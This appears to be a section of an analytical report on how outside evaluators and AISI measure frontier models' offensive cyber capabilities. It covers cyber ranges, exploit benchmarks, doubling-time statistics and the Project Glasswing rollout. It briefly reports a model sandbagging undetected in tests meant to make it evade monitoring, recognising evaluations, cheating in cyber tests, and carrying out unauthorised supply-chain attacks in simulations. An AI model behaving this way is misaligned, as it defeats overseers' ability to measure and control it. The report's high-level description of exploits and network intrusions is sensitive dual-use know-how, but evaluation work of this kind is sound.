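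## Tests by outside evaluators

OpenAI and Anthropic chose the targets for their attacks on browsers and operating systems, judged whether the attacks worked and decided which results to publish. An outside evaluator can write tests that the developer has never seen, set its own standard for success, give rival companies' models the same task and publish the failures. The fullest outside evidence on GPT-6 Astra comes from Irregular, a private company, and the AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the British government.

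### What outsiders need from the developer

An outsider who tests the public version of Astra mostly measures its refusals. Only OpenAI can switch off the safeguards or hand over a model before release, and it does so by choice. AISI describes its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as voluntary. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that the institute once again has access to major American models before their release. In the same article, Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, says that the government's new safety plans impose no obligations on AI developers. A company that disliked AISI's findings could presumably withhold its next model.

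The developer also chooses which version to hand over. According to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*, AISI tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra from November 10 to 13, and the model went on sale on November 17. If OpenAI changed the model in between, AISI would depend on the company to disclose the change.

Outsiders also know less than the developer about how a model behaves under test. A model that recognises a test might hold back and score below its real ability. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra could underperform on purpose without being detected in tests that pushed it to evade monitoring. It also found that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor did, as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Neither finding shows that the model held back in an outside cyber test, but they make a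 failure harder to interpret than a success.

Irregular sensibly left out the technical details of the flaws Astra found, because some products might still contain them, but this means readers can't verify the results. Irregular thanks OpenAI for its "commitment to testing and security" but doesn't say who paid for the work, how much computing power each attempt could use, or whether OpenAI could review the text. If OpenAI paid, Irregular had a reason to please a customer. That could have pushed the results either way, because a high score would help market the model to security companies and a low one would make it look safer to release.

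AISI doesn't depend on developers for funding, and it has published findings unfavourable to them. In September it reported that Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

### Irregular's test of real products

In Irregular's FrontierCyber test, the model attacks current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. The testers give it a security objective they can verify, but they don't plant a flaw or work out an attack beforehand. Some challenges require a zero-day, while others can be solved with a known flaw in a realistic configuration. Unlike in Sandbox Bench, some challenges may be impossible, so the highest achievable score is unknown.

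| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite (seven challenges) | 0% | 0% |
| All 226 challenges | 34 solved (15%) | 86 solved (38%) |

Astra solved two and a half times as many challenges as Sol, a gap too large to be luck on a test of this size. Irregular gave both models the same snapshot of the benchmark. Manufacturers keep patching real products, so a model tested a few months later would otherwise face different targets.

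The difficulty labels are less reliable than the totals. Both models did better on Hard challenges than on Medium ones, and Sol's scores hardly vary across the first three levels. Irregular has to predict the difficulty because the flaws aren't planted, so nobody knows how well hidden the easiest one is. The "Easy" label does seem informative for Astra, which solved 63% of that group, but a score on "Hard" challenges isn't a reliable measure of how a model copes with well-defended products.

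The zeros at the Elite level are also weak evidence. A model with a 20% chance of solving each of seven challenges would solve none of them about a fifth of the time (0.8⁷ = 0.21). Astra may be able to solve an occasional Elite challenge, but it is very unlikely to be able to solve most of them.

During the tests, Astra found several zero-days that Sol had missed. The most serious one Irregular describes is a memory flaw in a widely used open-source database. Astra built an exploit that ran arbitrary code with the database server's privileges, which would let an attacker on the network read the data. Irregular reproduced the flaw in several release lines, including the latest. A less serious flaw, on an up-to-date mobile device, let an app with permission to read text messages also change or delete them. Astra tested that exploit on its own app's databases before using it on the target message.

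Irregular also tested Astra on CyScenarioBench, a set of long, multi-stage attacks in which the model has to plan, adapt and recover when a step fails. Astra's average success rate was 59%, up from Sol's 27%, and it succeeded at least once in nine of the ten scenarios.

In a third suite of 22 short tasks, both models were already close to the maximum in two of the three areas. Astra averaged 100% and Sol 94% in simulated network attacks, and they scored 100% and 85% in finding and exploiting flaws. In the third area, evasion (avoiding detection), Astra scored 52% and Sol 51%. Astra's large gains elsewhere apparently did not make it better at avoiding detection, at least on these tasks.

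### The disagreement about hardened targets

Irregular concluded that the capabilities it observed in Astra "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". OpenAI had reported that Astra escaped the sandbox in the official release of a browser and gained root access on a hardened operating system. Both statements can be true, since a model may break one protected product and fail against others. But Irregular's assessment makes Astra seem much less capable than OpenAI's does.

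Part of the difference comes from the targets. Irregular's browser challenge had the content sandbox switched off, so solving it would not have counted as a success against a fully protected browser. Irregular doesn't name its fully hardened targets, and OpenAI doesn't name its browser or operating system, so outsiders can't tell whether any of these targets are the same.

Budgets probably matter as well. Astra's browser attack took 41 hours with up to 64 subagents. Running Irregular's 226 challenges one after another for 41 hours each would have taken more than a year. Irregular could have run many at once, but it seems unlikely that every challenge got that much effort. A study Irregular worked on with AISI found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do.

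The word "hardened" also has no agreed meaning. OpenAI places a model at its Critical level if it can develop zero-day exploits "in many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. The definition doesn't list the protections a hardened target must have. In the system card for Astra, OpenAI paraphrased the finding as "many well-protected systems", which is even looser. Irregular's "fully hardened" presumably means that every normal defence was on, and Astra's browser result would meet that standard if OpenAI's account is accurate.

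Differences in targets and budgets are the more likely explanations. A looser meaning of "hardened" might explain the operating-system result, but it can't easily explain the browser one, because OpenAI's experts moved that attack to the official release when they noticed missing defences. In Infobae's account of the GPT-6.2 tests, no model broke a fully protected target either, so Irregular's finding was probably not due to chance alone. Most likely, Astra can sometimes defeat a fully protected product when it has a large budget, but usually fails.

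### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

Most intrusions into companies involve many machines, and the attacker may never need a browser exploit. AISI tests models on such attacks, from start to finish, in simulated computer networks called *cyber ranges*. It built them because puzzles test only one skill at a time, though it still uses puzzles. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model scored 73% on expert-level puzzles, which no model could complete before April 2025. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's next evaluation put GPT-5.5 at 71.4% and Mythos Preview at 68.6%, a smaller gap than the one between Mythos Preview's two scores.

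AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes The Last Ones, a range that imitates a company network with about 20 machines in four subnetworks. The model starts with access to the network and must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking full control of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Each attempt may use up to 100 million tokens, which cost roughly $85 for Claude Opus 4.6.

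In April 2026 Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. A month later AISI tested a newer *checkpoint*, a saved version of the same model, and it finished in 6 of 10 (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). Shah takes this as evidence that a model can improve without a new release. Ten attempts per checkpoint are too few to establish that the success rate doubled.

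If a model's true success rate is p, the share of successes in ten runs will typically differ from p by about √(p(1 − p)/10), the standard error. The Wilson interval, a common 95% interval, contains every value of p for which the observed share lies within 1.96 standard errors of p. For 3 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 11% to 60%. At the lower end, the standard error is about 0.099, and 1.96 times that is 0.19, the distance between 0.11 and 0.30. For 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 31% to 83%.

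Both versions could therefore have the same true success rate, for example 45%. If twenty runs with nine successes were split at random into two groups of ten, the groups would differ by at least three successes about 37% of the time. GPT-5.5's results also varied, but by less. Digital Watch reports that it finished 2 of 10 attempts in its first evaluation, while Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports 3 of 10 in May.

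Ten runs are enough to show that a model can do the task. A model is very unlikely to complete all 32 steps by accident, so three finished attempts rule out a success rate near zero. The average number of steps completed also takes the failed attempts into account. Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for its predecessor, Opus 4.6. But the steps are not equally difficult, and AISI points out that a model may get stuck because it lacks a security skill or because it can't follow a long plan. AISI treats comparisons from its ranges as weaker evidence than those from its many short tasks, which it also uses to estimate doubling times.

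Cooling Tower, the second range, imitates an industrial control system. Mythos Preview failed it in April, but it got stuck in the part made up of ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. In May the newer checkpoint finished 3 of 10 attempts. The Decoder notes that no other model had passed this range, and GPT-5.5 did not complete it. The newer checkpoint's result is better evidence of progress than the change from 3 to 6 on The Last Ones, because the earlier version had never completed Cooling Tower. Even so, with only 10 attempts, its true success rate could be anywhere from 11% to 60%.

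Both ranges were easier than a real network. AISI had built in a route for the attacker, there were no defenders or defensive tools, and the model was not penalised for setting off alarms. In April, AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks to which it already had access. It also expected that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to show which models were best. By the summer, according to NIST, the American standards agency, four publicly released models with private weights had finished The Last Ones, the best two in 6 and 7 of 10 attempts.

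### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The range represents a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research, and this time AISI planted no route for the attacker. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, according to Diario TI. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI predicted no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

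Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* gives the fullest account of AISI's technical report. The test network has separate corporate, management and research sections, each with its own system for managing accounts. Administrators use a dedicated workstation, and the machines sign or encrypt internal traffic and run software that automatically looks for attacks. The model starts on a Linux machine with network access but no login for the company's systems. It has to gain administrative control of the Windows machines in the research section and prove it by recovering a value that Windows computes from the administrator's password. It gets no guidance beyond this objective.

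The results, which AISI published on December 1, 2026, come from runs without cyber safeguards. Mathur gives the run counts in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* and says AISI disabled internet access throughout.

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
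| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. In its fastest run, GPT-6.2 Astra broke in after 5 hours and 18 minutes, at a cost of about $50. Many headlines used that time, rounded to about five hours, but the median run took almost three times as long.

A dozen runs provide stronger evidence here than ten did on The Last Ones, because both Astra models succeeded every time. The Wilson interval is about 76% to 100% for 12 successes in 12 runs and about 74% to 100% for 11 in 11, so both models succeed at least most of the time under these conditions. The runs can't show that GPT-6.2 Astra is more reliable than GPT-6 Astra, but it was clearly faster and cheaper.

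Some of the saving came from lower prices. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* announced price cuts of 20% for new input and output and 60% for cached input, which is text the model has already processed. The median run used 73.1 million tokens. If that count includes cached text, the same run at GPT-6 Astra's prices would have cost somewhere between $210 and $250. Price cuts would then explain at most about a third of the fall from $429 to $168, and the rest must have come from GPT-6.2 Astra needing less computing. GPT-6.2 Astra also used fewer tokens in a typical run than AISI had allowed Mythos Preview for the easier range in April, so a bigger token budget doesn't explain its success.

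AISI said the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built or repaired their own tools, behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI had found cheating in all of its cyber evaluations by July, but here the models had little opportunity to look up an answer because the internet was off and there was no planned solution to find.

A misconfigured router helped the models by letting them make their connections look as if they came from inside the network, so they could reach protected servers without first breaking into the machines that face the outside. AISI's own checks had missed the fault. AISI calls this position "assumed compromise", although the models still had no passwords. Zero Energy therefore shows what Astra can do once it has a foothold, but gives little evidence of whether it could have gained one. The next version will fix the fault and test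 starts from both outside and inside the network. The comparison with Sol is still valid if Sol's runs had the same fault, because Sol would then have failed with the same head start.

Other shortcuts made the network easier to attack. AISI had turned off Credential Guard, a Windows feature that protects stored login secrets, because it didn't work well in the simulation. The machines lacked patches from September 2026 onwards. But Zero Energy had none of the careless users or forgotten old systems that real companies have. The NCSC thinks the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which most organisations now rely on, so it doesn't represent a typical company well.

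AISI's researchers said the results supported OpenAI's Critical rating for both models, according to Anews' *OpenAIs GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UKs toughest cyber test in just 5 hours* (2026). The result fits the part of OpenAI's definition that covers devising new attacks on hardened targets when given a high-level goal. It doesn't contradict Irregular, because an attacker can take over a network through weaknesses in how its machines trust each other without defeating a fully hardened product. But "hardened" has another meaning here, which allows for a disabled Windows protection and a faulty router.

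The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test* quotes AISI as saying the findings "should be read as a floor, not a ceiling". That is fair of the models' skill, since a better harness, a larger budget or a human partner could improve the results. But the models could do worse in a real attack, where defenders may respond. In April AISI had planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses to attacks, but Zero Energy had only automated protection, with no person or AI system watching for the intruder or trying to remove it.

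The median attack took 15 hours, which gives a security team a long time to notice something, and Irregular found no real improvement in evasion between Sol and Astra. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, warned against taking the result as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He expected such attacks to be detectable, though that helps a company only if its defenders react in time.

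## Turning results into a rate of progress

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a "rapid advance in cyber capability since April 2026". According to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI sees no evidence that the acceleration will slow. Zero Energy can't show how fast the advance has been, because GPT-5.6 Sol always failed and GPT-6 Astra always succeeded. Measuring a rate requires a metric on which many models, released over a year or more, have scored between zero and the maximum.

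### How to calculate a doubling time

A quantity that always takes the same time to double grows exponentially:

Q(t) = Q0 × 2^(t/D)

Here Q0 is the starting value of Q, t is the time since the start and D is the *doubling time*. Q might be the number of exploits a model produces, the money it steals in a simulation or the length of the tasks it can finish. When t equals D, the exponent is 1 and Q has doubled.

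To find D, analysts take logarithms, which turn the curve into a straight line:

log2 Q(t) = log2 Q0 + t/D

To estimate the doubling time, D, an analyst plots the base-2 logarithm of each model's score against the model's release date and fits a straight line. The slope of the line is 1/D, so if the logarithm rises by 0.25 per month, scores double every four months. Analysts usually include only models that were the best available when they came out, because smaller and cheaper models don't show how far the technology has advanced.

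If the doubling time is D months, the annual growth factor is 2^(12/D). A doubling time of 8 months means growth of about 2.8 times in one year and 8 times in two, while 4.7 months means about 5.9 times in one year and about 34 times in two.

If scores don't grow exponentially, fitting an exponential to them still produces a growth rate, but that rate can change with the start date. METR, a research non-profit, measures the length of the software tasks that models can complete. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives METR's doubling times as 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023, equivalent to 3.6-fold and 6.9-fold growth a year. The 95% intervals, 162 to 223 days and 107 to 161 days, don't quite overlap. Growth therefore probably sped up, in which case a single exponential doesn't describe the whole period.

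One way to estimate such an interval is to draw models at random from the list, with repeats allowed, fit the line again, and do this thousands of times. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) does this 10,000 times with METR's data. The spread of the results shows how much the estimate depends on which models are on the list, but not how much it depends on the choice of tasks.

### Counting stolen money

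Anthropic's shortest doubling time comes from SCONE-bench, which scores models by how much money they steal in a simulation. The targets are *smart contracts*, programs on a blockchain that hold and move cryptocurrency without a person approving each payment. Xiao, Killian and colleagues built the benchmark from 405 contracts that real attackers exploited between 2020 and 2025.

The model gets a contract's source code and a private copy of the blockchain as it stood at a chosen moment. It has 60 minutes to find a flaw and write a script that takes money. Software runs the script, and the attack succeeds if the model's balance has grown by at least 0.1 units of the blockchain's native currency. The testers convert the proceeds to dollars at the exchange rate on the day of the real attack. Each model gets eight attempts at each contract, and only the best one counts.

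To estimate a trend, Xiao and colleagues used only contracts that attackers had exploited after the models' training data ended. The simulated takings rose from $5,000 to $4.6 million in about a year, and the team calculated a doubling time of 1.3 months. Cheng and colleagues later gave the original doubling time as 1.1 months, for models before Claude Opus 4.5. The 1.3-month figure included Opus 4.5, which may explain the difference. At rates this fast, a small change in doubling time greatly changes the annual growth, which is about 600 times at 1.3 months and about 1,900 times at 1.1 months.

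Cheng and colleagues updated the test in May 2026 with 12 contracts whose exploits became public after January 1, 2026. When they counted the best of eight attempts, Mythos Preview took $35 million, $15 million more than any other model they tested. They estimated the doubling time for Anthropic's models since Opus 4.5 at 0.7 months.

Xiao and colleagues had a reasonable argument for counting money. Attackers care about how much they can steal, and a success rate doesn't measure how well a model exploits a flaw it has found. On a contract called FPC, GPT-5 took $1.12 million and Opus 4.5 took $3.5 million, because Opus 4.5 also looked for other pools of money with the same weakness and emptied them.

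Opus 4.5's total for the whole test was $3.7 million, so the FPC contract must have supplied about 95% of it, and the model's 12 other successful attacks only about $200,000. Two of the 19 contracts that any model exploited accounted for 92% of the money.

The sums also have little to do with difficulty. Xiao and colleagues compared the losses from 48 contracts with several measures of how complicated the code was, and found almost no correlation. How much a thief takes depends mainly on how much money the contract holds at the time. A model that learns to exploit one more contract may therefore add $500 or $15 million to its score. In the May test, Mythos Preview was the only model to exploit a contract called Makina, and Cheng and colleagues attribute much of its lead to the fact that it exploited every contract.

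The success rate rose much more slowly than the amount of money taken. Over the year, the money grew 920-fold, while the share of contracts that models could exploit grew 28-fold, from 2% to 56%. Calculated from only the first and last values, the money doubled every 1.2 months and the success rate every 2.5 months.

A doubling time of 0.7 months implies about 145,000-fold growth a year. If Mythos Preview's $35 million grew at that rate, after a year a model would take about $5 trillion from the same 12 contracts. Xiao and colleagues had expected the trend to level off eventually, and Cheng and colleagues wrote in May that it had not yet done so. The trend almost has to level off on this set, because Mythos Preview already exploits all 12 contracts and a better model could only take more money from each. The 0.7-month figure also comes from about half a year of releases, too short a period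 to support a yearly rate.

The takings aren't profit either, because the testers chose contracts they knew were vulnerable. Xiao and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 search 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Both models found two flaws worth a total of $3,694, and GPT-5's search cost $3,476, leaving a profit of $218.

A better measure of progress from the same project is the number of tokens a model needs for a successful exploit. That number fell by 65.8% between Opus 4 and Opus 4.5, which came out just under six months apart. An attacker could therefore get 2.9 times as many exploits from the same number of tokens, which implies a doubling time of about four months. The measure covers only contracts that the models could exploit, but a single contract holding a lot of money can't distort it.

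### AISI's cyber time horizon

A *time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a model completes at a stated success rate. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains how the institute calculates time horizons for security work. The tasks are self-contained exercises in skills such as reverse engineering and breaking into websites. AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and asked experts to estimate how long the rest would take.

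AISI then runs each model on the tasks, estimates how its success rate changes as tasks get longer, and finds the length at which the model would succeed 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. Task length is measured by how long an expert takes, regardless of how long the model spends.

AISI limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. It knows that this cap understates what models can do, but the cap keeps results comparable over time. Also, without the cap, the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

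In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. The UK government published this figure in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which said it applied to "some cyber tasks". In February 2026 AISI revised the estimate to 4.7 months, counting from late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

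The original and revised estimates both describe a trend across earlier releases, and in a short series a few strong models at the end can change the slope considerably. The revision therefore doesn't mean that progress nearly doubled in speed over one winter. AISI tested how much the February estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn. The estimated doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, equivalent to growth of between 7.6 and 5.3 times a year.

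Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then scored far above the trend. Sonnet 4.5, available by October 2025, had a horizon of 16 minutes, and six months of growth at the February rate would have raised that to about 39 minutes. The trend for the best models would have been somewhat higher, because Sonnet 4.5 wasn't the strongest model of its time at security work. But Mythos Preview completed all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. GPT-5.5 completed five of them on every attempt, and did the same on the sixth once AISI removed the token cap.

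AISI still thought it was too early to declare a new trend. To locate an 80% horizon, testers need tasks long enough for the model to start failing, and AISI's longest task was 12 hours. Mythos Preview's six successes in six tasks give a Wilson interval of 61% to 100%, so its true success rate on tasks of that length could be below 80%, or its horizon could be much longer than 12 hours. AISI also had few human timings for those six tasks, and it couldn't tell from two models released in the same month whether later ones would continue at the new pace.

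In its later statements, AISI described the pace in words. In July it called the two models' results some of the largest jumps it had seen since it began testing.

### Other published estimates

*AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of security tasks. A model's horizon is the time an expert needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. Horizons doubled about every five months, reaching six minutes for the best models of mid-2025. A follow-up that November, *Extending cyber task horizons* (Peters, 2025), acknowledged that each model had only one attempt per task.

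Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, later ran a study with ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that these capabilities have doubled every 9.8 months since 2019 and every 5.7 months since 2024. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both from February 2026, succeeded half the time on tasks that take people about three hours.

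| Estimate | Success rate | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peters, mid-2025 | 50% | About 5 months | 5.3 times |
| AISI, November 2025 | 50% and 80% | 8 months | 2.8 times |
| AISI, February 2026, from late 2024 | 80% | 4.7 months | 5.9 times |
| Lyptus Research, from 2019 | 50% | 9.8 months | 2.3 times |
| Lyptus Research, from 2024 | 50% | 5.7 months | 4.3 times |
| METR's software tasks, from late 2024, as calculated by AISI | 80% | 4.2 months | 7.2 times |

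Most of these estimates for the period since 2024 fall between four and six months. The studies aren't fully independent, since they all use METR's general approach and test many of the same models. But they use different tasks and human timings, so their agreement makes it unlikely that the trend is just an artefact of AISI's test.

The horizons are much less comparable across studies than the doubling times. Peters's horizon was six minutes in mid-2025, and Lyptus's was three hours in February 2026. Going from one to the other would take almost five doublings in about eight months, or one every seven weeks or so, whereas Lyptus's own data give a doubling time of 5.7 months. Most of the apparent growth must come from differences between the studies, such as the tasks, the budgets and the number of attempts. Drawing a line through figures from separate reports can lead to the same mistake.

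### How budgets and harnesses change the curve

Token budgets can change a horizon as much as a new model does. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the Lyptus study, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers gave it 10 million tokens instead of 2 million to retry the tasks it had failed. At one doubling every 5.7 months, that gain equals ten months of progress. Some of it may be luck, because the researchers gave the model a second chance only on tasks it had failed.

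AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, reports more generally that each doubling of the token budget raises the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. The budget doubles between four and five times, with each doubling adding about 5 points. For about 8% of the tasks, AISI's models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

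Models from November 2025 gained more from large token budgets than older models did, so a tester who keeps the budget fixed, as AISI does for its horizons, will probably understate how fast models are improving. A tester who gives each new model a bigger budget will mistake some of the effect of the extra tokens for an increase in skill. The effects of budget and skill are hard to separate, because making good use of 50 million tokens is itself a skill. The runs cost about $10 each on average, which an attacker could afford.

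Harnesses cause a similar problem. The research organisation RAND had novices and more technical users attempt difficult hacking puzzles using August 2025 models as chatbots. Most couldn't solve the harder ones, even with eight hours to work. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people with no security expertise can now solve all of these puzzles with a tool such as Claude Code, which lets the model run commands and act on the results. That is a large practical change for attackers, but it is weak evidence of how much the models alone improved, because the harness changed too. AISI and Irregular couldn't precisely separate the two effects in their budget study either.

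### Release dates and missing models

A trend line plots each model by its release date, but the model had its skills earlier. If the delay before release is always the same, every point shifts by the same amount and the slope doesn't change, but if the delay grows, progress looks slower than it is. For example, if two models are ready 12 months apart but the developer holds the second back for an extra two months of safety checks, their releases are 14 months apart, and a true doubling time of 4 months looks like about 4.7 months.

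Models can also improve under the same name. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes an early internal version of Mythos Preview, which was close to GPT-5.5, from the much stronger one that Project Glasswing participants received in April. Some people who doubted that Mythos Preview was a big advance were relying on results from the early version. Their doubts were reasonable for that version, but Anthropic didn't ship it.

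Saturation hides growth among the most capable models. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes Stanford University's AI Index on evaluations designed to stay hard for years that models saturated in months. METR excludes models with 50% horizons above 16 hours when fitting its trend, because its tasks can't reliably measure horizons that long. This is sensible, but those models are the most likely to show that growth has sped up. AISI's figure of 4.7 months likewise describes the trend before Mythos Preview.

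### A jump in pass rates or a jump in skill

An exploit works only if several steps in a row succeed, so steady improvement at each step can look like a sudden jump in overall success. With five independent steps, raising the success rate of each from 50% to 90% raises the share of attempts that produce a working exploit from about 3% (0.5^5) to 59% (0.9^5).

In the next example, the model's failure rate at each step halves every six months:

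| Months | Success at each step | All five steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3% |
| 6 | 75% | 24% |
| 12 | 87.5% | 51% |
| 18 | 93.75% | 72% |

The failure rate falls at the same pace throughout, but the pass rate rises almost eightfold in the first six months and by only about 40% in the last six. Someone who saw only the pass rate might report a breakthrough followed by a slowdown.

Retries can produce the same increase with no change in the model. If a model succeeds at each step half the time and the budget allows a second try at every step, its chance of getting through each step rises to 75%, and it completes 24% of exploits. This assumes that the model notices when a step has failed and that its second try is independent of the first, so real gains would be smaller. Even so, the effect of retries helps explain why larger budgets matter so much in long attacks.

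A time horizon is less prone to this distortion. If a model fails at each step with probability ε, it completes a task of n steps with probability (1 − ε)^n. Setting that equal to a chosen success rate q and solving for n gives:

n = ln q / ln(1 − ε) ≈ ln(1/q) / ε

The approximation holds when ε is small. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) concludes from it that the horizon grows roughly in proportion to 1/ε, so halving the failure rate doubles the length of task a model can complete. Under the formula, the 80% horizon is about a third as long as the 50% horizon, but both double in the same time. AISI's November estimate of an 8-month doubling time at both success rates is consistent with this, although the formula assumes that tasks consist of equally hard, independent steps, and real tasks don't.

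The fall in failures per step could therefore explain much of the rise from 2 to 181 working Firefox exploits. It can't easily explain why Mythos Preview also rose above AISI's time-horizon trend, because that trend already allows for longer tasks needing more steps. The AISI result is better evidence of a real jump in skill, though the size of the jump is very uncertain.

Epoch AI measured the jump by combining about fifteen security benchmarks, which mostly test exploitation, into one index. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5. Both intervals exclude zero, so chance alone probably doesn't explain either lead. A seven-month lead is a big surprise, but a much smaller one than you would expect from a ninetyfold rise in exploits.

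The index depends on judgements about the highest achievable score. ExploitGym's creators told Epoch AI privately that they thought 60% to 70% of its flaws were exploitable in the default setting, so Epoch AI used 65% as the maximum. By that standard, GPT-6 Astra's later score of 42.4% would be about two-thirds of the maximum. Epoch AI found that any maximum of 50% or more gave nearly the same results for Mythos Preview.

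Epoch AI found less evidence of a jump in discovering flaws. Mythos Preview raised fewer false alarms and was better at judging which flaws were serious. But Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in model usage, so companies were also searching much harder than before.

The jump seems to have been larger in security than in other work. When AISI added Mythos Preview to METR's software data, the doubling time fell only from 4.2 to 4.0 months, though METR's tasks may be too short to show the model's full lead. The best score on Epoch AI's general index, which covers many kinds of task, has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year according to Epoch AI. Security may have improved faster because developers trained for it. Or steady general improvement may have been enough to get models through the last few steps of an exploit, which would appear as a leap on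 tests that count finished exploits.

Whether the faster pace has continued since April is harder to judge. Between Sol and Astra, about two months apart, the number of real products and systems that the models broke in Irregular's test rose from 34 to 86 out of 226. Taken at face value, that is a doubling in about seven weeks. But at that pace a model would solve all 226 challenges about ten weeks after Astra, including some that may be impossible. Two results also can't show whether the trend has become steeper, because a line through two points always fits perfectly. To find out, testers would need several more models and many more tasks that take human experts days to finish, with a measured human time for each.

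## What happened after the models reached users

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it was sharing Mythos Preview with outside companies, many of which had already been using it for several weeks. A model that finds flaws quickly makes software safer only if people fix those flaws before attackers get a similar model. Anthropic's records of which flaws maintainers have patched, and tests of models that anyone can download, give a rough idea of whether that has been happening.

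### Who received Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted the model to members of Project Glasswing. Its launch announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to over 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

On June 2, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more members in over 15 countries. The new group covered industries that had been poorly represented, such as power, water and healthcare. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most partners could affect more than 100 million people.

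### The partners' 10,000 flaws

Anthropic published the first results on May 22 in *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (2026). After one month, the partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws in their own software. That averages about 200 each, and Anthropic said most partners had found hundreds. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high- or critical-severity. Its team thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers do.

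Outsiders can't check the total, because Anthropic published only that number and a few examples. In late September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) still cited the May figure.

Several partners told Anthropic that they were finding bugs more than ten times as fast as before. Some of that increase must have come from extra effort, which Anthropic's usage credits encouraged.

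Comparing the partners with similar firms that had no access to the model would help estimate how much the model contributed to the rise in disclosed flaws. Suppose the partners disclosed 150% more flaws than in the previous period, while the other firms disclosed 50% more. Access to the model might then explain a rise of about 67% (2.5 divided by 1.5 is 1.67). The result depends heavily on which firms the analyst picks. Firms that seldom publish their flaws would show little change whatever tools they used, so comparing the partners with them would make the partners' relative rise look larger than comparing them with other big software makers would.

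Anthropic didn't pick its partners at random, which would be a problem even with a well-chosen comparison group. It chose organisations with widely used code, and many of them also have large security teams. These firms might have disclosed many more flaws in 2026 anyway, using models already on sale. The number of flaws a firm discloses also depends on how quickly it fixes and announces them, so a firm that patches quickly would appear to have found more.

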